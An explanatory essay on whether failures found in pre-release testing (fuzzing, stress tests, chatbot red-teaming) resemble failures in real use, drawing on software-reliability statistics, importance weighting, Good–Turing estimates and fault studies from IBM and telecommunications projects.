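# Do failures found in testing before release resemble the failures that occur in use?

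## What it means for a test failure to resemble a failure in use

Developers test a program, a self-driving car or a chatbot before release to find problems they can fix and to help them decide whether to release it at all. In much of this testing, they deliberately try to cause failures. Testers feed a program corrupted files, send a careless pedestrian across the path of a simulated car, or try to talk a chatbot into giving harmful instructions. Developers, regulators and customers then treat the results as evidence about the product in ordinary use. They are assuming that the failures testers find resemble the ones users will meet, which can be true in one respect and false in another.

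### Faults and failures

Suppose a hotel's billing program calculates the length of a stay by subtracting the arrival day of the month from the departure day. A guest who arrives on the 3rd and leaves on the 7th is correctly billed for four nights. A guest who arrives on 30 April and leaves on 2 May is billed for minus 28 nights. The bad subtraction is a fault, which is a defect in the system. The wrong bill is a failure, which is an event where the system behaves wrongly. The fault is present during every booking, but it causes a failure only when a stay runs past the end of a month. It could cause thousands of failures, or none if no guest ever stays past the end of a month.

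In the standard vocabulary of Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a fault stays dormant until some input activates it. It then produces an error, a wrong state inside the system, such as the number −28 in the program's memory. If a later step corrected the negative number, the error would never become a failure. They add that most of the faults that survive development in large, complex software need rare combinations of internal state and outside requests to activate them, which is a good part of the reason testers miss them.

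A field failure is one that occurs in real use, after release. In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017), Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues distinguish field failures from failures in the developer's laboratory only by when they are discovered, since the same fault can cause both. However, they identify a class of faults that testers can hardly trigger before release. Their example is the load from millions of people streaming a major sports final at once, which no laboratory can reproduce; in 2016, the broadcaster CBS's app failed to show the Super Bowl to some customers.

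It is hard to say what counts as a single fault. One programmer might repair the hotel's program with a proper calendar function. Another might add the length of the month whenever the subtraction gives a negative number, which corrects the April bill but still charges a guest who stays from 3 March to 7 April for four nights instead of 35. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, argue that there is no objective answer to whether such a program had one fault or two, because in practice people define the fault by whatever change stopped the failures, and many different changes would have done so. They prefer to speak of a failure region, the set of inputs that a given change repairs. Counts of faults therefore depend partly on who made the repairs, whereas an observer can log a failure. The idea of a failure region also suits chatbots,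 because testers can describe the prompts that lead to failures even though nobody can point to a faulty line of code.

### How people use a system, and how it fails

How often the hotel's program fails depends on the guests as much as on the code. The usage distribution records how often each input or situation arises in real use. Software engineers call it the operational profile, and Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define it as the inputs together with their relative frequencies. If Q(t) is the probability that a user supplies input t, the chance that the program fails on its next run is

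θ = Σ Q(t), summed over every input t on which the program fails,

and the chance that it gets through N independent runs without failing is (1 − θ)^N.

Suppose the hotel's program has a second fault, a crash whenever a guest's name contains an apostrophe. If 1,000 of a year's 10,000 bookings run across a month's end and 20 others have an apostrophe in the guest's name, θ is 0.102, and the program has roughly a one-in-three chance of handling ten bookings in a row without a failure. The same code would have a much smaller θ at a hotel that mostly took one-night business stays, because fewer bookings would run across a month's end.

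A failure distribution describes how failures divide among kinds, causes and severities, and how often each occurs. In this hotel's year it consists of 1,000 wrong bills and 20 crashes. If a tester writes 100 test bookings, of which 40 have an apostrophe in the name and two others run across a month's end, the test log will show 40 crashes and two wrong bills. The tester has found both faults and both kinds of failure, but the log has twenty crashes for every wrong bill, whereas the hotel had fifty wrong bills for every crash.

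### Sampling and searching

A different tester could have drawn bookings at random, in the proportions in which guests make them. Frankl and colleagues call this operational testing, in which the tester "waits for failures to surface spontaneously". The tester with the apostrophes was doing what they call debug testing, choosing inputs that seem likely to cause failure. Any testing that looks for such inputs is search-based testing in the broad sense. It includes fuzzing (bombarding software with random or malformed input), stress testing (imposing extreme loads or conditions) and red-teaming (using people or programs to find a language model's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave).

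Sampling and searching serve different purposes. Musa and Ackerman give the testing of a finished system two functions: checking whether it works well enough to pass on, and improving it by finding failures and correcting the faults behind them. Sampling suits the first. If testers pick cases strictly at random from the operational profile, the failure rate they measure at the end of testing should match the rate in the field. Even a modest departure from random choice breaks this match, though testers can sometimes correct for it. In one project that Musa and Ackerman describe, testers limited repetition to save time, and the expected failure rate in operation was half the rate in test, so they could correct the estimate by dividing the test rate by two. No single divisor can correct for a search that makes one kind of failure a thousand times more common and leaves another unaffected.

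Search can take usage into account. Real-world trials of cars and other autonomous systems can be dangerous during development, so engineers also test them in simulation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks they carry out there: finding any disturbance that makes the system fail (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* explains the difference using a model p(X), which assigns a probability to each sequence X of disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements over several seconds. Falsification doesn't need this model. A search for the most likely failure picks the sequence with the highest p(X) among those that end in failure, so its result is only as realistic as p(X), which experts write down or a program learns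 from real-world data.

Search finds the important failures only if the testers' hunches about weak spots are right, as Frankl and colleagues point out. Sampling works only if the test inputs represent use, and use changes over time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from the chatbot developer OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues list new applications, world events, new tools and the seasons among the things that change what people ask a language model.

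A stress test can be sound even if it looks unlike ordinary use. Its purpose is to expose weaknesses, as when engineers load a bridge with far more lorries than it will ever carry. It can reveal weaknesses that sampling ordinary use would practically never reach. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A sample of one million has only about a one in ten chance of containing it. Frankl and colleagues, who are not strong advocates of search, grant that it is the only method with some hope of finding failures this rare.

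Frankl and colleagues caution that a search for failures can keep turning up ones that almost never arise in use. Developers who repair these in the order they appear may spend their budget without making the product noticeably more reliable. A successful search also doesn't show how reliable the product has become. A mismatch with real use starts to matter when someone uses the test log to predict failures in use or to decide what to repair first.

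### Four senses of resemblance

Test failures can resemble failures in use by being of the same kinds, occurring at similar relative rates, having the same causes, or being equally severe. Finding one of these similarities does not establish the others.

Suppose a chatbot answers plain questions about medicines correctly, but a red-teamer finds that it recommends a dangerous dose in reply to 300 of 1,000 questions written as rhyming riddles. After release, hardly anyone asks about medicines in rhyme, but the chatbot still recommends dangerous doses to a few users because it mixes up two drugs with similar names.

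The test failure and the failure in use were the same kind, since the model gave dangerous medical advice in both. The test was useless for estimating the rate, because failing on 30% of riddles doesn't measure how often users get a bad answer. The causes also differed, so training the model to handle riddles would not stop it from mixing up the drugs. The two failures might be equally severe, with both replies recommending a fatal overdose, or the confusion of names might usually produce a dose too small to do anything.

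The riddles may share a cause with failures in use if they worked because the model's safety training had covered only tidy prose. A frightened parent who types in misspelled fragments may then run into the same weakness. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), who studied failures in a large operating system for two years after its release, distinguish a fault from its trigger, the circumstance that turns it into a failure. A test can have an absurd trigger and still expose a fault that ordinary users will set off in other ways. This is the best reason to take a strange test result seriously, but somebody has to check whether the cause is shared, because the strangeness of the prompt is not evidence either way.

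Whether two failures are of the same kind depends on how narrowly the categories are drawn. A category as broad as "dangerous advice" will match almost any test to almost any field record, while one as narrow as "overdose recommended in reply to a rhyming riddle" will match none. Both records also need the same standard for what counts as a failure. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is supposed to do, not by the written specification alone, and they accept that people will sometimes recognise a failure only by its consequences and may dispute it even then. If testers count every doubtful reply while users complain only when they come to harm, the two records will differ even where the chatbot behaved identically.

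Severity must be judged separately because the same kind of failure can do very different amounts of damage. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when its harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude larger. A reply that gives a tester the wrong dose hurts nobody, so testers have to judge what it would have done to someone who followed it. Ranking failures by rate can also give a different order from ranking them by severity. Frankl and colleagues deliberately rank failures by frequency alone, noting that the consequences can vary greatly from one bug to another.

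Which sense of resemblance matters depends on the purpose of the test. A developer deciding whether to release needs to know how often failures occur and how severe they are, while an engineer making a repair needs to know the cause. The repair also changes which failures remain for users to encounter.

### Use with attackers

The users considered so far have been people doing ordinary tasks. Attackers choose inputs much as a tester does, by looking for ones that break something.

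In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work overnight while the central computers were busy. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and the machine checked the PIN the customer typed against the strip. Nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to another customer's, typed his own PIN and withdrew that customer's money. He then taught the trick to other criminals. A sample of honest withdrawals, however large, would not have included a card altered in this way. The probability of such a card appearing in use was practically zero until one person discovered the trick, and then it rose because the trick worked.

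Anderson and Needham call a network under an enemy's control "Satan's computer", in contrast to "Murphy's computer", on which things go wrong by chance. For systems with such enemies, *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) extends the idea of usage to include the population of attackers and their behaviour as well as normal operation. The paper also distinguishes how a fault came to exist from how it causes a failure. The thief deliberately exploited a blunder by the bank's designers, so an accidental fault led to an intentional failure.

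Failures per hour or per thousand uses are then a poor measure, since a vulnerable system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues propose measuring the attacker's effort instead, including money, time, skill and experience. For red-teaming, this means that whether a real attacker would put in as much effort as the tester did matters more than how many of the tester's prompts succeeded.

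Searching for failures comes closer to representing use when some users are attackers, because attackers search too, but only if testers look in the same places they do. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and electricity meters in which most real security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. Direct attacks on the encryption, which people commonly imagine to be the danger, were rare. Testers who only tried to break the cipher would have missed most of the failures that occurred in use.

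### Four fields of evidence

Ordinary software has the longest history of bug reports from both testers and users. Self-driving cars drive in real traffic during testing, with a human driver ready to take over. Reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, can fail any number of times in simulators without endangering anyone. People can type anything into language models, the systems behind chatbots, so a developer's records of real conversations can contain both ordinary requests and attacks.

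## What probability theory predicts

Probability theory gives part of the answer before anyone opens a bug report. The failure rate in use, θ, adds up the usage probabilities Q(t) of all the inputs on which a product fails. Testers who pick input t with some other probability V(t) will see failures at the rate

Σ V(t), summed over the same failing inputs.

The failure rates in testing and in use are sums over the same faults, but the two rates can differ by any amount. The hotel's program failed on 10.2% of guests' bookings and 42% of test bookings because the tester used apostrophes more often than guests did.

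### Correcting a test log for use

Someone who knows both distributions can undo the distortion by giving each failure in the log a weight of Q(t)/V(t), which is how many times more often the input arises in use than in testing. For n tests the corrected estimate is

θ ≈ (1/n) Σ Q(t)/V(t), summed over the tests that failed.

Statisticians call this importance weighting. At the hotel, stays across a month's end made up 10% of the year's bookings but 2% of the tests, so each wrong bill in the log counts as 5 failures. Names with apostrophes made up 0.2% of bookings but 40% of the tests, so each crash counts as 0.005 failures. The two wrong bills and 40 crashes therefore count as 10.2 failures. Dividing by the 100 tests gives 0.102, the true failure rate for the year's bookings.

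The correction can't help with inputs that the testers never try. If the program also crashed whenever a company paid the bill, and the tester wrote no company bookings, the log would contain no such crash to multiply. For the method to work, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, require the test distribution to give some probability to everything that can happen under the distribution of interest.

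This weighting also needs numbers that people seldom have. If an estimate of Q(t) is ten times too high for one kind of input, that kind's contribution will be ten times too high as well, and no one could detect the mistake from the log. Relative frequencies are enough, since dividing by the sum of the weights of all the tests, including those that passed, cancels an unknown constant. But Frankl and colleagues point out that an input-by-input profile of use is far too detailed to obtain in many applications, and that even a crude one takes considerable effort. V(t) can be just as hard to determine. A red-teamer who tries whatever seems promising could not say how likely she was to type a particular prompt.

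Even when both distributions are known, very large weights can make the estimate badly wrong. If the hotel's tester had drawn the 100 bookings at random, with a 2% chance each time of a stay across a month's end, there would be about a one-in-eight chance of drawing no such stay. In that case the estimate would be near 0.002, a fiftieth of the true rate. It would also look precise, because every failure in the log would carry the same tiny weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging this kind of estimate by the spread of its own sample.

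They also worked out that the method needs roughly e^D tests, where D is the average of log(Q/V) over inputs drawn from use, a standard measure of mismatch called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With far fewer tests, an estimate can easily be badly wrong. Because D is an exponent, long scenarios need many more tests than short ones. Suppose a simulated pedestrian repeatedly chooses whether to step towards the road, and each independent choice has a probability of 1/2 of being a step in the tests and 1/10 on real streets. By their formula, a scenario of 10 choices needs about 40 tests, one of 50 choices about 100 million, and one of 100 choices about 10^16.

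The number of tests needed to estimate the rate of a single rare failure depends on how closely the tests match the uses that end in that failure. A search that concentrates on the failing inputs, in roughly the proportions in which users supply them, therefore needs far fewer tests than sampling from ordinary use. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the same theorem to the design of rare-event simulations, notes that a few very large weights can dominate the more traditional variance-based calculations. The method suits engineers who test trained agents in simulators, because they can specify the distributions of both the tests and the simulated use.

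### What repair leaves behind

Importance weighting assumes that the program stays the same, whereas developers test largely in order to change it.

Suppose a program has three faults. Each use triggers fault A with probability 1 in 1,000, fault B with probability 1 in 10,000 and fault C with probability 1 in 1,000,000. Testers run 10,000 tests drawn from real use and log every failure. Developers wait until all the tests have run, then fix every fault that appears in the log. On average, the log will contain ten failures from A, one from B and 0.01 from C, so about 91% come from A. If the company released the program without the fixes, users would see failures in the same proportions.

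A fault remains after the repairs only if none of the 10,000 tests triggers it. The chance of that is about 1 in 22,000 for A, 37% for B and 99% for C. Multiplying each chance by the fault's rate and adding the results gives the expected failure rate after the repairs, which is about 38 failures per million uses, down from 1,101. B accounts for about 97% of the remaining rate.

Although these tests represented use perfectly, the log is a poor guide to the failures that follow. If every repair works, the log and the later field record have no fault in common. They may still share broader kinds of failure, since A and B could both be mistakes about dates. But a difference between the bugs testers reported and the bugs users reported is no evidence that the testing was unrealistic, because good testing followed by repair produces the same difference.

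The 97% is an average over many imaginary test runs. In about 63% of them the testers find B, and users normally encounter only C, once in a million uses. In the rest they miss B, and it causes about 99% of the failures.

Testers could instead search with a method that is equally likely to hit any of the three faults. If this method produces as many failures per test as sampling does, each fault has a 367 in a million chance of causing a failure on every test. A third of the failures in the log will then come from each fault, although A causes 91% of the failures in use. Each fault also has the same chance of escaping detection, so A's expected share of the failures after repair is still 91%.

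| Expected failures per million uses | From A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 1,101 |
| After 1,000 tests sampled from use | 368 | 90 | 1 | 459 |
| After 1,000 tests by equal-chance search | 693 | 69 | 0.7 | 763 |
| After 10,000 tests sampled from use | 0.05 | 37 | 1 | 38 |
| After 10,000 tests by equal-chance search | 25 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 28 |

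Sampling does better over 1,000 tests because it concentrates on A, the fault that affects users most. By 10,000 tests, sampling has almost certainly found A and has little chance of finding C, so the search does better on average. But the search has a 2.5% chance of missing A altogether, in which case the released product fails once in every thousand uses.

In real projects too, faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures from the testing of a military-style command and control system whose programmers fixed faults as failures revealed them. By the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th, it had run for 74,364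 units, and the estimate was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. By Adams's figures, some faults in large systems cause an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### Testing to find faults and testing to measure reliability

The table is a small case of a model that Frankl and colleagues built to compare operational testing, which samples from use, with debug testing, which looks for failures. Earlier comparisons had mostly asked which method was more likely to make a program fail. They asked how often the program would fail in use after developers had repaired everything the tests exposed. If fault i causes failures at rate q_i in use and a single test hits it with probability d_i, then after T tests the expected failure rate is

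E(Θ) = Σ q_i (1 − d_i)^T, summed over the faults.

Operational testing is the special case in which d_i equals q_i, so a test is as likely to detect a given fault as a run in use is to fail because of it.

With only one fault, debug testing gives the more reliable product whenever d is greater than q. If debug tests cost more than operational tests, and both rates are small, debug testing gives the more reliable product when d times the number of debug tests the budget allows is greater than q times the number of operational tests it allows. With many faults, debug testing is sure to give the more reliable product if it is better than operational testing at detecting each one. Frankl and colleagues suspect that debuggers usually have this case in mind, and they call it a very strong assumption.

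Debug testing may be better than sampling at finding some faults and worse at finding others. The outcome then depends on how debug testing divides its effort between the more and less damaging faults. If the chances of hitting each fault must add up to a fixed total, a tester who can run only one test should put the whole total on the fault that users would meet most often. A fault that users would meet less often should never get a higher chance than one they would meet more often. As the number of tests grows, the best allocation approaches an equal chance for every fault, which is why the equal-chance search overtook sampling in the table.

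Frankl and colleagues call a search that keeps exposing trivial faults the "debugger's nightmare". One of their numerical examples shows how good a tester's intuition has to be. A program has one large fault, which causes a failure once in 100 uses, and five small ones, which each cause a failure once in 1,000. Six tests are available to reduce the total failure rate from 0.015 to 0.01, which requires finding either the large fault or all five small ones. The debug tester aims one test at each fault, with a 50% chance of finding each small one (500 times its failure rate in use) and a 1% chance of finding the large one.

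The debug tester has a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, against 9% for operational testing, but only about a 4% chance of reaching the goal, against 6%. If the debug tester's chance of finding each small fault rises from 50% to 70%, the chance of reaching the goal rises to 18%. A tester who is certain to find all five faults is guaranteed to reach it. Frankl and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, but it shows how steeply the benefit of a search can fall when the tester's hunches are good but imperfect.

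Debug testing produces a more reliable program than operational testing if testers guess well which faults will trouble users, but a less reliable one if they guess poorly or look for the wrong faults. Frankl and colleagues cite preliminary results suggesting that even when debug testing does better on average, it may be more likely to deliver an unacceptably bad program.

A debug tester cannot tell from the number of repairs whether serious faults remain, because a tester who has removed all of them may have made as many repairs as one who has removed none.

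The model makes repair look easier than it is by assuming that every repair works and introduces no new fault, that testers notice every failure, and that all testers would repair the same failure in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini are particularly worried about bad repairs to safety-critical software, because nothing limits how much harm a new fault can do.

### Estimating what testers have not yet seen

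Nobody knows the values of q_i in a real program, so the expected remaining failure rate can't be calculated directly. But when tests are sampled from use, the formula also gives the expected probability of drawing something new, which statisticians have a simple way to estimate. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised this method during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, illustrate the problem using an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws n balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and wants to know the chance that the next ball will have a new colour. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of colours seen exactly once, divided by n. It works because any ball in the record, had it been drawn last, would have been a new colour only if no other ball in the record had the same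 colour. The share of balls whose colour appears only once therefore estimates how often a draw at this stage produces a new colour.

With faults A, B and C, the estimate is right on average but almost useless in a single run. Usually none or one of the faults will cause exactly one failure in 10,000 tests, so the estimate will be 0 or 100 failures per million uses, while the expected figure is 38. The method needs many more than three classes of event.

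Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, counts paths through the code instead of faults. He compares fuzzing to an ecologist catching insects in a rainforest who wants to know how many species she has not yet caught. Each test input is an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program and whether it crashes the program.

Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input will take a new path. After 24 hours, 95 paths had come up once in 124.8 million inputs, and the chance had fallen below 1 in a million. Any crash would also count as a new path, so the chance of a new path should be an upper limit on the chance that the next input crashes the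 program, even when the run has found no crashes.

Ecologists estimate the number of unseen species at about f₁²/2f₂, where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. The same formula can estimate how many paths remain to be found in testing. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice, which implies about 1,430 still to find. After a week it had found 5,392, and the estimated total had settled at 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate of the total was nearly a thousand too high.

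These estimates describe the next input from the same source as the tests. If the source is a fuzzer, they cover only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate, in the proportions in which it generates them. They apply to users only if the tests are drawn from the distribution of inputs in use, which Böhme's framework also allows. The estimates also count only failures that are recognised. In the libjpeg-turbo run, a separate tool detected memory errors, and a picture with the wrong colours would have counted as a success.

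The theory also assumes that the chance of drawing each species stays fixed, but AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and builds on them. In 2018 Böhme found that the resulting bias shrank as testing went on. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that when a fuzzer adapts in this way, the standard estimators substantially understate the true risk, and an engineer who trusts them may stop testing orders of magnitude too soon.

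The Good–Turing estimate errs in the opposite direction, by being too high, when testers count code elements instead of whole paths, because many elements run only together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the 100th test enters a long, unexplored branch. The number of elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such element. There are 3, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the new estimator had about a fifth of the old one's typical error, and a tester who used the old one to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time as one who used the new one.

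### How rare a failure can testing rule out?

If a product fails in a fraction θ of uses, its chance of getting through n tests drawn from use without a failure is (1 − θ)^n, which is about 5% when θ is 3/n. Statisticians therefore use a "rule of three": after n tests with no failures, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten thousand tests without a failure support a claim of fewer than 3 failures in 10,000 uses. A claim of fewer than one failure in a million uses requires three million tests without a failure, and a product that failed exactly once per million uses on average would fail at least once during those tests about 95% of the time.

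Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same limit by asking what an observer should believe. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the product, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so after a thousand hours without failure, the observer should give the system only an even chance of running for a thousand more. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. The same observer would have to see a system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of running for another billion.

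An observer may start with an opinion about the program's reliability, but Littlewood and Strigini show that anyone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand must have more or less believed in the million hours beforehand. They find the evidence that could justify such a belief weak. If a company's methods have succeeded on ten similar projects out of ten, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success on the eleventh at 11/12, far below the confidence an airliner requires. A mathematical proof of correctness applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave something out. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their judgement not enough.

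Faster computers have removed only part of the obstacle. Böhme recalls that researchers in the 1990s thought 100 million test runs impractical, but by 2018 Google's fuzzing service was generating about ten trillion inputs a day. Because those inputs come from fuzzers, testing without a failure sets a very low upper limit on the failure rate per fuzzed input but no limit on the failure rate in use. Developers of language models face the same problem when testing for harms that might arise once in many millions of conversations, because they need both enough conversations and a realistic mixture of them.

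Repairs make the demonstration longer still. Each repair may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that it hasn't except to run the program for a long time without a failure. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on software failing so rarely. Draft guidance for British nuclear plants took this approach in 1991. However good the software seemed, engineers could not assume that it would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, a rate that 30,000 tests without a failure would support. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the required reliability.

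## Software records from before and after release

Software companies keep bug reports from both testers and customers, so a researcher can compare one product's failures before and after release. Fixing the bugs found in testing would by itself make the two sets of reports differ, but the records, unlike a formula, can show where the surviving faults were and why testers missed them.

### A few faults cause most of the failures

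In a study published in 1984, Ed Adams of IBM examined several years of failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products and traced each failure to its origin. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, summarise his figures, sorting the faults by how often one user would run into each.

| Average time between failures, for one user | Share of all faults | Share of all failures |
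|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A fault in the bottom row causes about 3,000 times as many failures as one in the top row. The top two rows contain 61.6% of the faults but cause 2.9% of the failures, while the bottom two contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures. The distribution of faults was almost the same in all nine products, even ones as different as an operating system and a Cobol compiler, and the top row made up between 31% and 35% of the faults in each.

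IBM learned of faults this rare only because the products had so many users. With 5,000 installations, somebody would run into a 5,000-year fault about once a year.

Adams asked whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet caused them problems. Installing a fix takes work, and the fix may itself be faulty. According to Cobb and Mills, he found that most failures resulted from earlier attempts at repair. He concluded that most of the benefit came from fixing a small number of frequent faults, which show up early in a product's service life. For most faults found after customers had used the code for a combined total of some hundreds of months, the typical customer would do better to wait for a problem than to install the fix.

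A list of faults is therefore a poor guide to how much trouble users will have, and Cobb and Mills use the figures to argue for testing software on a sample of its expected uses. They calculate that the next repair from such sampling lengthens the average time between failures 21 times as much as the next repair from coverage testing, in which testers try to run every path through the code. The calculation assumes that coverage testing finds a rare fault as easily as a common one, which Cobb and Mills assert rather than measure. It also applies only to the next repair, and sampling loses much of its advantage once testers have fixed the few faults that cause frequent failures.

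Adams's records begin at release, so they include only faults that IBM's testing had missed. They don't show whether the faults that the testers caught were equally lopsided.

### Do the same modules fail before and after release?

Researchers who compare records from before and after a release usually count the faults in each module, one of the units that make up a large program. Many engineers expect a few badly built modules to cause trouble throughout a product's life. If they are right, the faults found in testing at least show which modules will give users problems, even if developers have fixed all of those faults.

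Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, compared faults found before and after release in two successive releases of software for telephone exchanges. They examined 140 modules with 1,669 faults from one release and 246 modules with 3,646 faults from the next. They counted a fault as found before release if it appeared in the developers' function and system tests. They counted it as found after release if it appeared in the first year of operation or in site tests, which took place after engineers had connected the software to a telephone network.

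A tenth of the modules contained all the faults found after the first of these releases, and a tenth contained 80% of those found after the second. But most of the faults found before release (93% for the first and 77% for the second) were in modules that had none afterward.

In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) call the result devastating for the common practice of judging a module by the faults per line that testers find in it. They think a high number is more likely to indicate extensive testing than poor code, which makes it "worse than nothing" as a measure of quality.

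About 90% of the modules in that release had no faults afterwards, so they would have held about 90% of the test-found faults even if faults before and after release were unrelated. The 93% is therefore evidence against the idea of persistently bad modules, but it is hardly evidence that a bad record in testing predicts a good one in use.

Fenton and Ohlsson also had no data on how hard the testers had worked on each module, which Fenton and Neil call the key missing explanation. Testers may have found few faults in a module because they neglected it. Customers' habits also matter, because customers do not find faults in code they never run. To show how testing effort and customer use could produce the pattern, Fenton and Neil built a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. When they entered a complex design, careless testing and heavy use, the network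 gave a 75% probability that testers would find few faults per line and a 63% probability that users would meet many failures. The probabilities came partly from the modellers' judgement, so the network makes the explanation plausible but does not show that it is what happened at the telephone company.

Two later studies found the opposite. Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, followed three telecommunications projects and found that modules with many faults before release tended to have many after it. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, found the same in five releases of software for mobile telephone exchanges. The correlation between a module's faults before and after release ranged from 0.27 to 0.88.

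Galinac Grbac and colleagues also report figures from all three studies that allow a fairer comparison than the percentages of test-found faults alone. For every project except Fenton and Ohlsson's second release, they give the share of the code in modules that had faults after release.

| Project | Share of code in modules with no faults after release | Share of test-found faults in those modules |
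|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson, first release | 88% | 93% |
| Andersson and Runeson, project 1 | 68% | 36% |
| Andersson and Runeson, project 2 | 59% | 29% |
| Andersson and Runeson, project 3 | 30% | 13% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues, release 1 | 50% | 26% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues, release 2 | 12% | 10% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues, release 3 | 8% | 3% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues, release 4 | 50% | 25% |
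| Galinac Grbac and colleagues, release 5 | 12% | 2% |

If a module's record in testing had no bearing on its record after release, the two percentages in each row would be roughly equal, though not exactly, because a module's size only weakly predicted its number of faults. They are close for Fenton and Ohlsson's first release. In seven of the eight later projects, the modules with no faults after release had contained at most about half their proportionate share of the faults found in testing. The later studies therefore support the idea that some modules are persistently bad. But the fall from 93% to as little as 2% exaggerates their disagreement with Fenton and Ohlsson, because in some of the later projects very little of the code was free of faults after release.

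The studies also meant different things by "after release". Andersson and Runeson included only the first months of operation. Galinac Grbac and colleagues had no reports from operation and counted only faults from site tests, so their "after release" was another round of testing. They argue that customers' reports could only have lowered the percentages of test-found faults in trouble-free modules. That is true, but every new fault would also have reduced the amount of trouble-free code. Even in Fenton and Ohlsson's second release, about two-thirds of the faults found "after release" came from site tests.

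Andersson and Runeson suggest that some modules have more faults throughout their lives because they are central to the design. But a module that handles every telephone call also gets more tests and more use than one that prints an annual report, so more faults could be found in it both before and after release even if its code were no worse.

Differences in testing effort can reverse the pattern within a single company. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which the 38.4% of modules that had looked sound in testing accounted for 94.4% of the faults in the field. This result did not recur on the next project, although the same experienced developers used the same languages and tools. Wu and colleagues attributed the difference to how much reviewing and testing each project had received. By contrast, researchers studying Eclipse, a free programming environment,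 found correlations of about 0.9 between the number of faults reported in a file before release and the number reported after.

Shape of Code's *Percentage of methods containing no reported faults* (2025) tries to explain why faults cluster by using a preferential attachment model, in which the more mistakes have been found in a method (a small unit of code), the more likely another is to be found there. The model fits the observation that most reported faults involve only some of a program's methods. But developers who look hardest where they last found a bug would produce the same clusters, so the fit doesn't show whether the clustering comes from the code or from where developers look.

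A module's record in testing gives a reasonable first guess about where later faults will be. The accuracy of that guess varies too much between projects for a company to rely on it without checking its own earlier releases. The record also doesn't show what kind of failures users will see or how often.

### Why faults escape testing

Gazzola and colleagues studied bug reports to find out why testers had missed faults that users later found. The reports covered three add-ons for Eclipse, the office suite OpenOffice, and Nuxeo, a web content management system. The researchers inspected 567 reports and analyzed 119 in detail (63 for the Eclipse add-ons, 26 for OpenOffice and 30 for Nuxeo). They judged 83 of the 119 faults (70%) to be very hard or impossible to find before release.

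They blamed the other 36 on poor testing. For example, Subversive, an Eclipse add-on that tracks versions of files, reported a conflict between two identical files because programmers had made the same changes to both on separate branches of a project. Detecting conflicts was one of its main jobs, so its developers should have tested such a basic case.

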